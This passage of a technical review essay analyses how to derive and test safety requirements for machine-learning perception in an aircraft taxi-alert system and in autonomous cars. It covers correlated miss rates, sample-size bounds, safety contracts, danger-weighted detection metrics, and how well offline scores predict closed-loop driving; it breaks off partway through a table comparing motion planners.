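The tolerable miss rate depends heavily on the confirmation rule. It would rise to about 0.17 if five detections were enough and fall to about 0.08 if the software needed seven. The accuracy requirement also depends on the network's speed, so an engineer can't set it without knowing the timing. If a slower processor delivered only six images in the same time, and the software confirmed a sign after detecting it in three of them, a miss rate of 0.1 would cause the component to fail to confirm a sign in 1.3 × 10⁻³ of cases, over six times the objective.

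The most useful result of Pai's derivation is that a strict objective for the system can be compatible with a modest score for the model, such as a recall of 0.9, because the system has many chances to see the same sign. An engineer who applied the objective directly to single images would allow only one miss in 5,000 and might reject every available model, although the system doesn't need one that accurate.

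The earlier analysis of the same system, *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), was even more lenient. According to Pai, they allowed a miss rate of 0.19 and required only five detections. They used a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events and fits poorly when nearly one image in five is a miss, though they acknowledged that a binomial distribution would be more precise. With their miss rate and number of detections, Pai's formula gives a failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴. This is twice the objective, although it happens to equal the allowance per flight before the halving.

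Pai also corrects their fault tree, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function, even though an alert can fail to appear while all the equipment is working. Both corrections seem right, but they change the result much less than correlation between images does.

### Where 26,393 comes from

To work out how many samples a test of the miss rate needs, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent samples and a tolerance ε,

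P(measured and true miss rates differ by more than ε) ≤ 2 × e^(−2nε²).

Calling the right-hand side δ and solving for n gives n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²). Pai sets δ to 10⁻³, chosen in proportion to the objective. The tolerance ε is half the difference between the required 0.1 and the tolerable 0.124, which is 0.012. Then n ≥ 7.601 ÷ 0.000288, which rounds up to 26,393.

If the network misses at most 10% of such a sample, its true miss rate is very probably below 11.2%. Under the binomial formula, the component would then miss about one sign in 10,000, half the rate the objective allows.

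Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution of inputs. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative, which would need only about 7,000 samples at a miss rate near 0.1. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of samples either method needs.

Requiring independent samples greatly increases the amount of data needed, because 12 images from one approach to one sign are not 12 independent samples. If each approach counts as only one sample, the test needs 26,393 approaches, or more than 13,000 flights at two signs per flight. A video archive with 26,393 frames might contain only a couple of thousand approaches.

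### Misses that come together

The same difficulty affects the confirmation rule much more seriously. At ten images a second and full taxiing speed, the aircraft moves 1.5 metres between images, and the sign, the light and the dirt on the lens stay the same. A network that always gives the same answer to the same image will often give the same answer to a near copy. Pai concedes that successive images are correlated and that the condition of independence "is not met".

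The table shows four networks that all have a recall of 0.9 and differ only in how their misses are spread. The confirmation rule is Pai's.

| How the misses are spread | Chance of missing a sign | Multiple of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| independently, 10% of all images | 0.00005 | 0.25 |
| 1% of signs missed in all 12 images; for other signs, 9.1% of images, independently | 0.010 | 50 |
| independently, but 50% of images in fog (5% of taxi operations) and 7.9% otherwise | 0.019 | 97 |
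| 10% of signs missed in all 12 images, other signs never | 0.1 | 500 |

In the last row the errors are fully correlated, so twelve images are no better than one, and the component misses one sign in ten.

Real errors will lie between the first row and the last, but the second row shows that a little correlation is enough to violate the objective, even when nine-tenths of the network's misses are independent. To stay within the objective, a network with a recall of 0.9 could always miss no more than about one sign in 6,700. In the third row, the misses are independent given the weather, but the failure rate is still almost a hundred times too high, which cannot be seen from the average over both kinds of weather.

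The binomial formula assumes that errors on different images are independent, so it can underestimate how often a network fails to confirm a sign. Under that assumption, a network that missed 2% of images would fail to confirm a sign less than once in a billion taxi operations, which would justify using it for far more than warning pilots. One faded sign at a busy airport would be enough to push the actual rate higher if the network missed it in image after image.

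### Pai's reply

Pai replies that the binomial model serves only to set the requirements. Verifiers must test the component against all ten requirements on realistic sequences of images, with all their correlation. Pai adds that random errors lie between the ideal case, in which the network is always right, and the worst case, in which it is consistently wrong. On this view, requirements derived from random errors are the minimum, and a component that meets them also meets the objective.

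The restriction on verification is right, and it makes the procedure safe, because one of the ten requirements is the objective itself, that the component shall fail to confirm a sign in fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. A component that meets this requirement is good enough however its errors are correlated. But the safety argument then depends entirely on testing this requirement directly, and the recall of 0.9 adds nothing to it. All four networks in the table have that recall, so a tester who measures it cannot tell them apart, even with perfectly realistic data.

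The claim that the requirements are the minimum doesn't hold for recall either. Suppose a network misses each sign in the first five images, when the sign is far away, and detects it in the next seven. Its recall is 7 ÷ 12, or 0.58, but the software still confirms every sign. This pattern is plausible because distant objects are harder to detect. A recall of 0.9 is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the objective. It is a reasonable design target and helps developers decide whether a network is worth building into the component.

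One of the other requirements fits poorly with the confirmation rule. Pai limits the share of misses in a sequence to 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation, which allows at most two misses out of 12. If testers applied this limit to every sequence, a network with independent misses at the permitted rate of 0.1 would exceed it in about 11% of sequences, even though the software still confirms a sign after six misses.

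### False alarms and robustness

Pai's derivation covers only taxiing with a No Entry sign present, so it leaves out false alarms. Requiring more detections to confirm a sign reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose the network reports a sign in 10% of the images that contain none, again independently. The chance of six or more false reports in 12 images is then 5.4 × 10⁻⁴. A ten-minute taxi contains 500 separate sequences of 12 images, so about one taxi in four would bring a false alert, and crews would soon stop paying attention to the alerts. Requiring seven detections would cut the chance per sequence by a factor of ten, but it would also lower the tolerable miss rate to 0.08. Pai says that the requirements are too optimistic without false alarms and plans to add them.

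The derivation also assumes that the camera works and is well mounted, that nothing nearby resembles a No Entry sign, that no images get lost or corrupted, and that pre-processing doesn't distort them. It doesn't account for robustness either. Pai regards most robustness failures as a sign of a badly defined operational design domain, and proposes counting them within the same error budget of 0.124. If disturbed images used up 0.04 of the budget, for instance, only 0.084 would remain for ordinary ones. Engineers have to run perturbation tests to find out how much of the budget a given disturbance uses up.

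### Safety contracts

An average miss rate leaves out how the misses are grouped, so a better requirement would include it. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, use a form in which this is possible. A safety contract for a model M consists of assumptions A about its inputs and guarantees G about its outputs:

for every input i, A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

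The output must satisfy the guarantees whenever the input satisfies the assumptions. No real network does this for every input, so the working requirement is that the guarantees hold with at least a stated probability, given that the assumptions hold.

Their example is a pedestrian detector for automated driving. One assumption is that street furniture or a baby stroller may hide part of a person. The guarantees limit the misses and false alarms per frame and the position error in pixels. These limits are symbols without values, however, such as FN% for the misses. Burton and colleagues leave it to the system's engineers to argue that the eventual numbers are strict enough. Pai's derivation is an attempt at that argument for a simpler system.

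Burton and colleagues also report a small experiment that suggests how errors could be correlated across frames. They trained a network on street scenes, selected ten internal feature maps that respond to people's lower bodies, and then covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 test images. The share of pedestrians for which each map was active fell from 80–85% to 5–25%. Some drop was certain because the maps were already known to respond to legs, and the experiment doesn't measure how many pedestrians the network would have missed. But a person standing behind a parked car stays half hidden for many frames in a row, and a network that relies on legs may miss that person in all of them. They point out that an overall test score may not reveal such a weakness.

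Burton's later paper, *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), lists what a guarantee can contain. Besides an average failure rate, a guarantee can set a maximum number of successive errors or require errors to be equally distributed across classes of input. For the braking aid, a guarantee might be that in at least 9,998 of 10,000 approaches, the network misses the sign in no more than six of the 12 images. This is equivalent to Pai's objective and does not assume independence.

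Some mathematical proofs of safety already depend on limits of this sort. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) reviews the assumptions behind such proofs for computer-controlled physical systems. It describes one proof that holds only if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. The review finds that analysts more often leave the quality of perception unstated and seem to assume that sensing is accurate.

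Software can also calculate the detector's requirement from contracts. *Pacti* (2023) presents a tool that takes a safety contract for a whole self-driving vehicle and a contract for its controller, and computes the requirement that the object detector must meet. In its example, a car approaches a crosswalk, and the controller's contract relates the detector's true-positive rates to the probability that the car behaves safely. This again links the detector to the car's safety through an error rate for each class, so the calculation is only as good as those rates' description of the errors the controller will encounter.

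A stricter variant bounds the errors themselves. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses perception contracts, which enclose everything a perception module may output over part of its environment. If the real module stays within these bounds, engineers can prove that a car keeps to its lane, even if the module's errors are correlated. However, engineers construct the bounds from data, so whether the module stays within them outside that data is again a statistical question.

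The third network in the table, which does badly in fog, needs a separate contract for each situation. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the operational design domain by weather and time of day and estimate a failure probability for each combination. They tried this with a current object detector on a public collection of driving images. Over all conditions, the detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people, a recall of 0.653. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 of 22, from which they estimate a recall of 0.25. With so few cases, the true value could easily be 0.15 or 0.4.

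The pooled figure looks very certain because it rests on so many people, but it describes the foggy situation badly. When Herd and colleagues recombine their situations, they get the same overall recall but about 21 times as much uncertainty. They still treat the trials within each situation as independent, with a constant failure rate. Separating the situations therefore addresses the third row of the table but not the second, because the network can miss a sign in every image of it even in clear daylight.

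### Testing the objective itself

The remaining option is to test the system-level requirement directly and count whole approaches instead of images. If a component fails with probability p per trial, it passes n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure probability that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

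p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three (the exact constant is 2.996). To show a failure probability below 2 × 10⁻⁴, testers need about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without one missed confirmation. That is fewer than the 26,393 independent samples needed for recall, and it tests the objective directly, whatever the correlation between images. For a warning system, a manufacturer could collect this much data given enough time. The approaches would have to cover different airports, signs and weather in realistic proportions, because 15,000 passes by the same sign would prove very little.

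The test is also hard to pass. Even a component with a true failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the allowed maximum, has a 53% chance of at least one failure in 15,000 approaches. With one failure, the testers need about 23,700 approaches in total to support the same claim.

For an objective of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the rule of three requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years. All of these hours would have to be flown with one version of the model, because retraining produces a different function and hours flown with the old version no longer count in full.

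Burton argues that a lower target requires a more exact estimate, and that direct measurement alone will typically not be enough. He wants engineers to add evidence about what causes errors and how well the surrounding software catches them. This evidence can support a stronger claim than test hours alone, but it relies on assumptions that need justification.

Redundancy is the most familiar example. If the objective is 10⁻⁹ per operation, two separate detectors could each fail once in about 31,600 operations, and 95,000 failure-free trials would be enough to test either one. As with the camera and radar in the braking car, this holds only if their errors are independent. An engineer would still need the three billion trials to show by testing alone that both fail together no more than once in a billion operations.

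## Detection scores weighted by danger, tested against simulated collisions

Pai's braking aid looks for one kind of sign, so every missed sign is equally serious. A car's detector reports many road users at once, and it could miss most of them without changing how the car drives over the next few seconds. mAP, the usual detection score, doesn't account for this difference. Since 2020 several groups have proposed scores that give dangerous errors more weight. One compares the plans a car would make with and without the errors. Another weights each missed object by the harm a collision would do, and a third checks whether the predicted box covers the side of the object that faces the car. Only the third score's inventors have compared theirs with collisions in a simulator, and they had few detectors to compare.

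### Comparing two plans

*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) introduces planning KL-divergence (PKL), a score based on the idea that a detection error matters if it would change how the car drives.

To compute the score, an evaluator first trains a planner, a neural network that predicts where a car will be over the next four seconds. The planner receives a top-down view of the map and of the boxes around all objects during the past two seconds. For each future time step, it estimates the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre square of the surrounding area. Philion and colleagues trained theirs on 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 twenty-second drives through Boston and Singapore.

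The evaluator then runs the planner twice on the same scene, once with the boxes that human annotators drew and once with the detector's boxes. This produces two probability maps, P and Q, for each time step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far Q departs from P, and the evaluator adds it up over the time steps:

PKL = Σ (over time steps) Σ (over squares x) P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

A perfect detector scores 0, and higher values are worse. Evaluators calculate the score for every sample in a dataset and report the mean and median, according to *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024). The median is a poor guide to safety because a detector could ruin the plan in two out of five samples without raising the median much.

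A simplified example has one time step and two squares, one before a pedestrian crossing and one beyond it. With a pedestrian on the crossing, the planner gives the squares probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9, and PKL is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) = 1.76. If it misses a parked car instead, and the probabilities shift only to 0.88 and 0.12, PKL is 0.002.

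If the crossing is empty and the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there, the two maps are swapped and PKL is again 1.76. PKL measures how much the plan changes, so an error that makes the car hit someone can get the same score as one that makes it stop unnecessarily.

Philion and colleagues tested PKL by deleting five vehicles at a time from the true objects. PKL rose more when the deleted vehicles were close or fast, while the nuScenes detection score (NDS), the standard score on this dataset, hardly depended on their distance or speed. Half of NDS is mAP, and the other half rates the position, size, orientation, speed and attributes of the boxes that match a real object. They also showed people scenes on which PKL and the standard scores disagreed, and the people sided with PKL 79% of the time. This is evidence that PKL matches human intuition about danger, but it doesn't involve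 any collisions.

The planner is fairly crude. Its most probable square was the right one 19% of the time, and lay 1.27 metres from the car's true position on average. It also isn't given a destination. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020), a follow-up analysis on nuScenes, notes that the planner may be unable to predict whether the car will turn left or right at an intersection, so part of the score can reflect a turn the car never makes. But the same analysis shows that PKL responds to context as intended, giving errors less weight when the car is stationary. One detector had an mAP of 0.49 whether the car was stationary or moving slowly, but its PKL was 0.13 when the car was stationary and 1.24 when it was moving slowly.

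### Weighting objects by the harm of missing them

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) defines the weights with explicit rules, so it needs no trained planner. They presented the work at a conference in 2020 and posted it online in December 2025.

For detection, their metric starts from the mean of two older scores, MOTA without identity switches and the average overlap of matched boxes, and requires more overlap for nearby objects. For each missed object, the evaluator extrapolates the object's path and the car's path for slightly longer than the car needs to brake. If the two would come closer than a minimum safe distance, the miss is critical. The evaluator estimates the speed of the possible impact and looks up a factor, 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries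 and 0 for a probable death. It then multiplies each frame's score by the lowest factor in that frame. Another factor lowers the score for late detections and reaches zero when the delay exceeds the car's braking time.

In a scene from KITTI, another public driving dataset, a detector finds five of nine objects and makes no false detections. Its precision is 100%, but its safety score is 0 because one of the four objects it misses is a cyclist in the car's path. The safety score can also reverse a ranking based on mAP. Across the longer KITTI recordings, the detector Faster-RCNN beat YOLOv3 on mAP by 0.64 to 0.51 but lost on the safety score by 0.46 to 0.48. The safety gap is small, and Volk and colleagues give no uncertainty for it.

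A score between 0.4 and 0.6 is rated "good, low probability of minor injuries". Both detectors fall in this range, although YOLOv3 missed 40% of the objects and Faster-RCNN missed 27%. A detector could also be rated "good" after missing a car in a situation that risks serious injury. If it found the other nine of ten objects promptly and with perfect boxes, its base score of 0.95 would be multiplied by a factor of 0.5, giving 0.475.

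Volk and colleagues say they set the factors by dividing the range from 0 to 1 among four levels of harm, and that stricter factors would have made the scores drop too fast to tell the levels apart. This is a reasonable way to design a scale, but it is unrelated to how often people get hurt.

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) revise this metric in *EPSM* and extend it to lanes. They argue that the older version counts some dangers twice, because late detection and collision risk are strongly correlated, and that its safe distances work poorly in critical situations. In EPSM, each object gets a criticality between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if a collision is one second away and close to 0 if it is four seconds away. Near misses, traffic from behind and any pedestrian within a few metres also count. The evaluator multiplies criticality by severity, which comes from statistical models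 fitted to real crashes. In the total, the worst case has a weight of 16, the second worst 4 and the others 1 each.

A separate score rates how well the system has found its lane, because the two tasks interact. A missed car in the next lane is less dangerous if the system knows exactly where its own lane ends. EPSM combines the two scores in a way that favours the worse one:

S = 1 − (((1 − S_objects)⁵ + (1 − S_lane)⁵) ÷ 2)^(1/5)

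A perfect object score combined with a lane score of 0 gives 0.13, whereas a plain average would give 0.5. The evaluator then adds a small bonus or penalty, depending on whether a missed object is in the lane the system identified as its own.

Gamerdinger and colleagues applied EPSM to 4,995 frames from 159 scenarios that each end in a collision. In one scenario, the detector never reports a car approaching from the left. Over 28 frames, the object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93. Averaged over all frames, F1 is 0.974 and EPSM is 0.552. However, the detections came from a statistical model of a lidar sensor and were not used to drive a car. The experiment therefore confirms that EPSM reacts to the misses it was designed to capture, but it is still unknown whether a system with a higher EPSM has fewer collisions.

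EPSM also relabels the old bands. A score between 0.4 and 0.6 is now labeled "bad", although it still corresponds to a low probability of minor injuries. A result that passes under the 2020 wording can therefore fail under the 2025 wording.

### Covering the side that faces the car

PKL and the two safety metrics mostly concern which objects a detector misses. A detector can also find an object but put it in the wrong place. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) concentrate on this second error in *USC*. They posted a first version in September 2022 and published the final one, with new formulas and a driving test, in 2024. USC stands for Uncompromising Spatial Constraints. The first constraint is that the predicted box must enclose the true box in the camera's view. The second is that, seen from above, the predicted box must be no farther away than the true one along the sides that face the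 car.

Each constraint has a number between 0 and 1. The first is the share of the true box that the predicted box covers in the camera's view:

IoGT = area of (P ∩ G) ÷ area of G

P is the predicted box and G the true one ("ground truth"). Unlike IoU, IoGT doesn't penalise a box for being too large. The second number, the average distance ratio, uses three points on each box seen from above, namely the closest point (c) and the outermost corners on the right (r) and left (l). With g for a point's distance from the car on the true box and p for the same distance on the predicted box,

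ADR = ∛(R_c × R_r × R_l), where R = g ÷ max(p, g) for each point

USC = IoGT × ADR

For example, a delivery van 2 metres wide, 2 metres high and 4 metres long is straight ahead of a camera, with its rear 10 metres away. The camera is level with the middle of the van. Two detectors each return a box of the right size, but box A is one metre too close and box B is one metre too far away.

| | Box A (rear at 9 m) | Box B (rear at 11 m) |
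|---|---|---|
| Overlap (IoU) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Error of the centre | 1 m | 1 m |
| IoGT | 1 | 0.83 |
| ADR | 1 | 0.91 |
| USC | 1 | 0.75 |

Both boxes share three of their four metres with the true box, and each covers five metres in combination with it, so their overlap scores are equal. In the camera's view, box B is 10/11 as wide and as tall as the van, so it covers (10/11)² = 0.83 of it. A brake controller that uses box B will leave a metre less space than intended, and the car might hit the van, whereas with box A the car will stop a metre early.

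(The distance ratio appears with a different "max" in Liao and colleagues' 2026 paper, apparently by mistake. With that formula, box B would get an ADR of 1.)

USC gives the maximum score of 1 to any box that satisfies its constraints, even one three metres too close. A car that often detects vans three metres too close will brake at the wrong times, so Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) proposed a graded version in *EC-IoU*. Ego-centric IoU keeps the usual overlap but weights each point of the true box by (d_centre ÷ d)^α, where d is the point's distance from the car, d_centre is the distance of the box's centre, and α sets how strongly the score favours nearer points. With α = 2, box A scores about 0.65, box B 0.55 and the box three metres too close 0.18. Because the score is graded, developers can also include it in the loss that the training algorithm minimises.

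### Twelve detectors in a simulated car park

A score for matched boxes leaves out misses and false alarms. Liao and colleagues average USC over the matched boxes in each class and then over the classes, which gives a score called mAUSC, and combine it with the nuScenes score:

NDS-USC = ½ × (NDS + mAUSC)

To see whether this predicts collisions, Liao and colleagues ran a closed-loop test, in which the detector's output drives the car and so changes what the detector receives next. They used the driving simulator Prescan and a valet-parking scene in which a pedestrian crosses the car's path. A simple rule applies the brakes fully when the detector places something too close ahead. They tested 12 camera-based detectors, of which two are baselines and ten are fine-tuned versions of a single model, PGD. Each detector drove 100 runs. The researchers then correlated the detectors' collision rates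 with their scores.

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, had run a larger closed-loop test without USC. They trained eight lidar-based architectures and tested each after 36 and 72 hours of training, for a total of 16 detectors. They ran each detector with the same planner on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres through dense city traffic in the simulator CARLA. They also included scores that measure the distance in metres between the plan made from detected objects and the plan made from true objects, a simpler measure related to PKL.

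| Score | Correlation with collision rate, 12 detectors (Liao and colleagues) | Correlation with number of collisions, 16 detectors (Schreier and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 | 0.903 |
| NDS | 0.806 | 0.907 |
| mAUSC | 0.814 | |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 | |
| mAP with nearer objects weighted more | | 0.955 |
| Average distance between the plans | | 0.770 |
| Distance between the ends of the plans | | 0.653 |

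These are absolute values, so 1 would mean that collisions decrease exactly linearly as the score improves. In the first column, mAUSC alone is hardly better than NDS. The combination is much better than either, presumably because NDS covers the misses and false alarms that mAUSC leaves out.

Twelve detectors are very few for such a comparison. If they were independent, the standard approximation would give 95% confidence intervals for the correlation of 0.75 to 0.98 for NDS-USC, 0.43 to 0.94 for NDS and 0.21 to 0.91 for mAP. These intervals overlap, but a paired test might still separate the scores, since all are computed for the same detectors. The detectors are also far from independent. Ten are siblings, and they probably differ mostly in the kind of error that USC counts, because USC's fine-tuning method rewards boxes that cover the near side. That would favour USC over the other scores.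 The test has only one type of scene and one braking rule, and with 100 runs per detector, each collision rate could be off by up to ten percentage points.

The experiment does show that mAP can be a mediocre guide to collisions when the detectors are similar. In Schreier and colleagues' test, mAP was a very good guide, probably because some of their detectors were much better overall than others, and any sensible score would rank a good detector above a half-trained one. A developer choosing between ten versions of one model is in the situation shown in the first column.

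Schreier and colleagues' results weaken the case for planner-based scores. They computed the distances between plans with the same planner that drove the car, which should have been ideal conditions, yet plain mAP predicted collisions better. This may be because, as in the phantom example, a difference between plans includes harmless changes as well as deadly ones. Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL itself and used only one planner, so they advise against relying on planner-based scores alone but do not reject them.

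The simplest idea, dividing each detection's weight by its distance, produced the highest number in the table. But it lowered the correlation with CARLA's overall driving score, which also counts how much of the route the car completes. Schreier and colleagues explain that the weighting rewards defensive driving. A car that stops very often has few collisions but may complete less of the route.

### Rankings that change

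*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) compared nine detectors on nuScenes, some using cameras, some lidar and some both. Camera-based detectors looked much better on mAUSC than on the usual measures of box accuracy. They estimate distance poorly, but many of their errors are boxes that are too large or too close, which USC does not penalize. PGD and BEVFusion, which had strong conventional scores, looked weaker on mAUSC than expected.

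Among the camera-based detectors, PETR beats PGD by more than three points on NDS but scores 64.10 to PGD's 64.19 on NDS-USC. Liao and colleagues averaged these values over three training runs, and a difference of 0.09 points is best treated as a tie. PETR's lead on NDS therefore disappears on NDS-USC, which is enough to change a purchasing decision, but there is no sign that PGD is safer.

Liao and colleagues give a clearer example when they compare cars that rely on their own sensors with cars that also receive data from roadside sensors. Counting only objects visible from the car, roadside lidar raises mAP from 57.0 to 67.5. Nearly all of that advantage disappears when boxes are matched by EC-IoU instead of ordinary overlap, with scores of 55.1 and 55.8. The extra lidar removes phantom objects, but it also tends to shift the remaining boxes slightly away from the car, which the standard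 score does not distinguish from a shift toward it. With cameras and lidar combined, most of the advantage remains under EC-IoU (60.9 without the roadside sensors and 68.4 with them).

### SparseDrive's collision rate

SparseDrive is an end-to-end driving model, which means that developers train detection, prediction and planning together as one network. In the 2026 paper, Liao and colleagues added EC-IoU to the detection part of its training loss and changed nothing else. They trained each version ten times, and on average collisions fell by nearly 30%.

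| | Standard training | With EC-IoU, α = 2 | With EC-IoU, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0.111% | 0.086% | 0.078% |
| NDS | 52.43 | 51.68 | 51.46 |
| EC-IoU | 42.46 | 43.15 | 43.25 |
| Distance from the human driver's path | 0.59 m | 0.60 m | 0.60 m |

The version with the fewest collisions has the lowest NDS, so anyone choosing by that score would have picked a version with more collisions. In the original EC-IoU experiment, on KITTI, a model trained with EC-IoU outperformed one trained with ordinary IoU even on mAP. Safety-aware training can reduce accuracy, but evidently doesn't always do so.

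Liao and colleagues measured the collision rate in an open-loop test, so their description of the result as an improvement in system-level safety is too strong. SparseDrive plans a path for each moment in the nuScenes recordings, but the next images show what happened when a human drove, whatever the plan was. A collision in this test means only that the planned path runs into the place where another road user was recorded. No one brakes or swerves in response, and the model never has to recover from its own earlier decisions. The closed-loop result with the 12 detectors doesn't apply here, because it concerned a different score, different models and a separate braking rule.

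The absolute numbers of collisions are also small. The nuScenes data in the follow-up analysis of PKL contained 6,008 samples. If SparseDrive's test set is about that size and each sample counts once, 0.111% is roughly seven collisions and 0.078% roughly five. Averaging over ten training runs makes the results more stable, but all ten are tested on the same few difficult moments. The consistent order of the results from standard training to α = 4 suggests a real effect on these recordings, but its size in traffic is unknown.

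### Chosen weights and missing pass marks

All of these scores depend on someone's judgement about danger. In PKL, that judgement is implicit in the planner, so a different planner can give a different score. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) compares PKL with a rival score that uses the costs a planner assigns to its options as well as the plan it selects, and finds phantom objects that are serious by one score and nearly irrelevant by the other. In the comprehensive safety metric and EPSM, the judgement is in the factors, the bands and the weights of 16 and 4. USC has fewer settings, but someone still chose to weight NDS and mAUSC equally and not to penalise any box for being too close.

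Dependence on a planner is a defect in a public leaderboard, where entrants have different planners or none. But an engineer building one vehicle with one planner needs a score that reflects how that planner reacts to errors, provided that someone recomputes it whenever the planner changes. Explicit weights have a similar advantage, because a safety engineer can read them, dispute them and replace them with values from the vehicle's own hazard analysis. mAP also has weights, but they are all equal, which is the hardest choice to defend.

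A more serious problem is that NDS-USC doesn't yet have a pass mark, as Liao and colleagues concede. They open their paper by asking what score a model needs before anyone may deploy it, and note that the EU's AI Act requires "an appropriate level of performance". A correlation can't supply a pass mark, because it stays the same if every collision rate is divided by a thousand. A set of 12 detectors that hit the pedestrian in 20% to 40% of runs and a set of 12 that do so in 0.02% to 0.04% could both produce the value 0.925.

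In their 2026 paper, Liao and colleagues try to convert a detection score into a number of collisions. They assume that an intersection with a mix of human drivers and automated cars has 5.48 collisions a year. They multiply an assumed correlation of 0.8 by the year-to-year variation in collisions (the square root of 5.48, or 2.34) and divide by a typical variation in detection scores of 5 points. By this calculation, each additional point prevents 0.37 collisions a year, and the 7.5 points gained from roadside sensors prevent 2.81, or 51%.

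The paper acknowledges that its estimate rests on strong assumptions. A more basic problem is that the variation in collisions is random scatter between years, unrelated to differences between detectors. The result therefore depends on how many intersections are counted together. Four identical intersections have a combined 21.9 collisions a year with a variation of 4.68, and the same formula then gives 5.6 collisions prevented by the same sensors, or 26%. Finding the real slope would require measuring collision rates with detectors of different quality in the same traffic.

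Besides its graded score, USC has a yes-or-no form that could lead to a pass mark. It checks whether a box covers the facing side of the object. Engineers can count the failures, and the condition could serve as a guarantee in a safety contract of the kind Burton and colleagues describe, for instance for all pedestrians within braking distance. Engineers would still have to work out from the safety objective and the brake controller how often the condition may fail, as Pai did for missed signs, and count whole encounters instead of single images.

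## Offline scores compared with the behaviour of the whole system

Counting whole encounters requires running the system, in a simulator, on a road or with real users. Several research groups have tested the same models both on recorded data and inside a running system. Liao and colleagues did this with 12 detectors in their simulated car park, and others have done it with models that steer a car or plan its path, and with medical chatbots. The offline driving scores in common use until about 2023 hardly predicted how well a model would drive. Newer ones predict it much better, at least in simulators. In the chatbot trial, a model's exam scores barely predicted how well people would do with its help.

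### Equal errors, unequal driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 neural networks to steer a car in CARLA, the simulator that Schreier and colleagues later used. Each network received a camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left at the next intersection", and returned a steering angle. An automated expert controlled the throttle and brake. The networks differed in depth, training method and amount of training data, which ranged from 12 minutes to 80 hours of driving.

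For the offline score, the researchers averaged the squared difference between each network's steering angle and the expert's on recorded drives. In the closed-loop test, each network steered the car on 25 trips in a town and weather absent from its training data, and the researchers counted the trips it completed. Among the better half of the networks, the correlation between the two results was only 0.39 in absolute value.

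Two of the networks had the same squared error in the new town, 0.0066, but one completed 1 trip in 25 and the other completed 14 in 25. The network that completed more trips was trained on a balanced dataset, in which large steering angles were as common as small ones.

Leaving out the worse half of the networks probably lowered the correlation, but a developer often has to choose among similar models, as with Liao and colleagues' detectors.

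### Drift and averages

Every image in a recording comes from a car that an expert kept in the middle of the lane, so a network that steers slightly left still gets its next image from the middle. If the network were driving, the next image would come from slightly further left. At 50 km/h, a steering error that turns the car by half a degree per second puts it 6 centimetres off its line after one second and 1.5 metres off after five. An error of the same size that changed direction every tenth of a second would have the same average size in an offline test, but the car would stay almost exactly on its line.

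A good driver would notice the drift and correct it, but the recording contains no images that could show whether the network would. Codevilla and colleagues had such images from two more cameras, pointed 30 degrees to the left and right. Including these in the offline test raised the correlation between offline scores and completed trips from 0.39 to 0.77. Using recordings in which they had deliberately disturbed the steering raised it from 0.39 to 0.54.

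Averaging hides a different kind of failure. The researchers examined two networks that had similar offline accuracy and often deviated from the expert's steering angle. The one that made a large error in a turn crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The other completed most of its trips.

Real dashboard videos have the same problem. Codevilla and colleagues checked how often three existing networks correctly predicted whether a human driver would accelerate, brake, turn left or turn right. Overall accuracy ranged from 78.0% to 83.3%, and all three networks were right about 90% of the time on straight stretches. In turns, accuracy ranged from 32.4% to 50.7%, a gap of 18 percentage points that the overall scores concealed.

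A better formula helped somewhat. Counting the images in which the error exceeded a set fraction of the correct angle gave a correlation of 0.64. This count also picked out the best driver in 10 of 12 comparisons, against 6 for the squared error. Adding up the errors over successive images did not help, although the drift argument gives reason to expect that it would. Drift is a convincing mechanism, but this experiment doesn't show how much of the disagreement it explains.

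### A better forecast and a worse drive

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found something worse than a weak correlation between offline scores and the behaviour of the whole system. They used nuPlan, a benchmark and simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The planners it tests receive a detailed map and the true positions of all other road users, so the results concern planning alone.

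The open-loop score measures how closely a planned path matches the human driver's path over the next eight seconds. In the closed-loop test, the planner drives the car for 15 seconds. It earns points for progress, comfort and distance from other vehicles, and usually gets zero for the scene if it causes a collision. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | How it works | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
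|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | small network that receives only the car's own motion and the centre line of its lane | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | learned from human driving | 83 | 55 |
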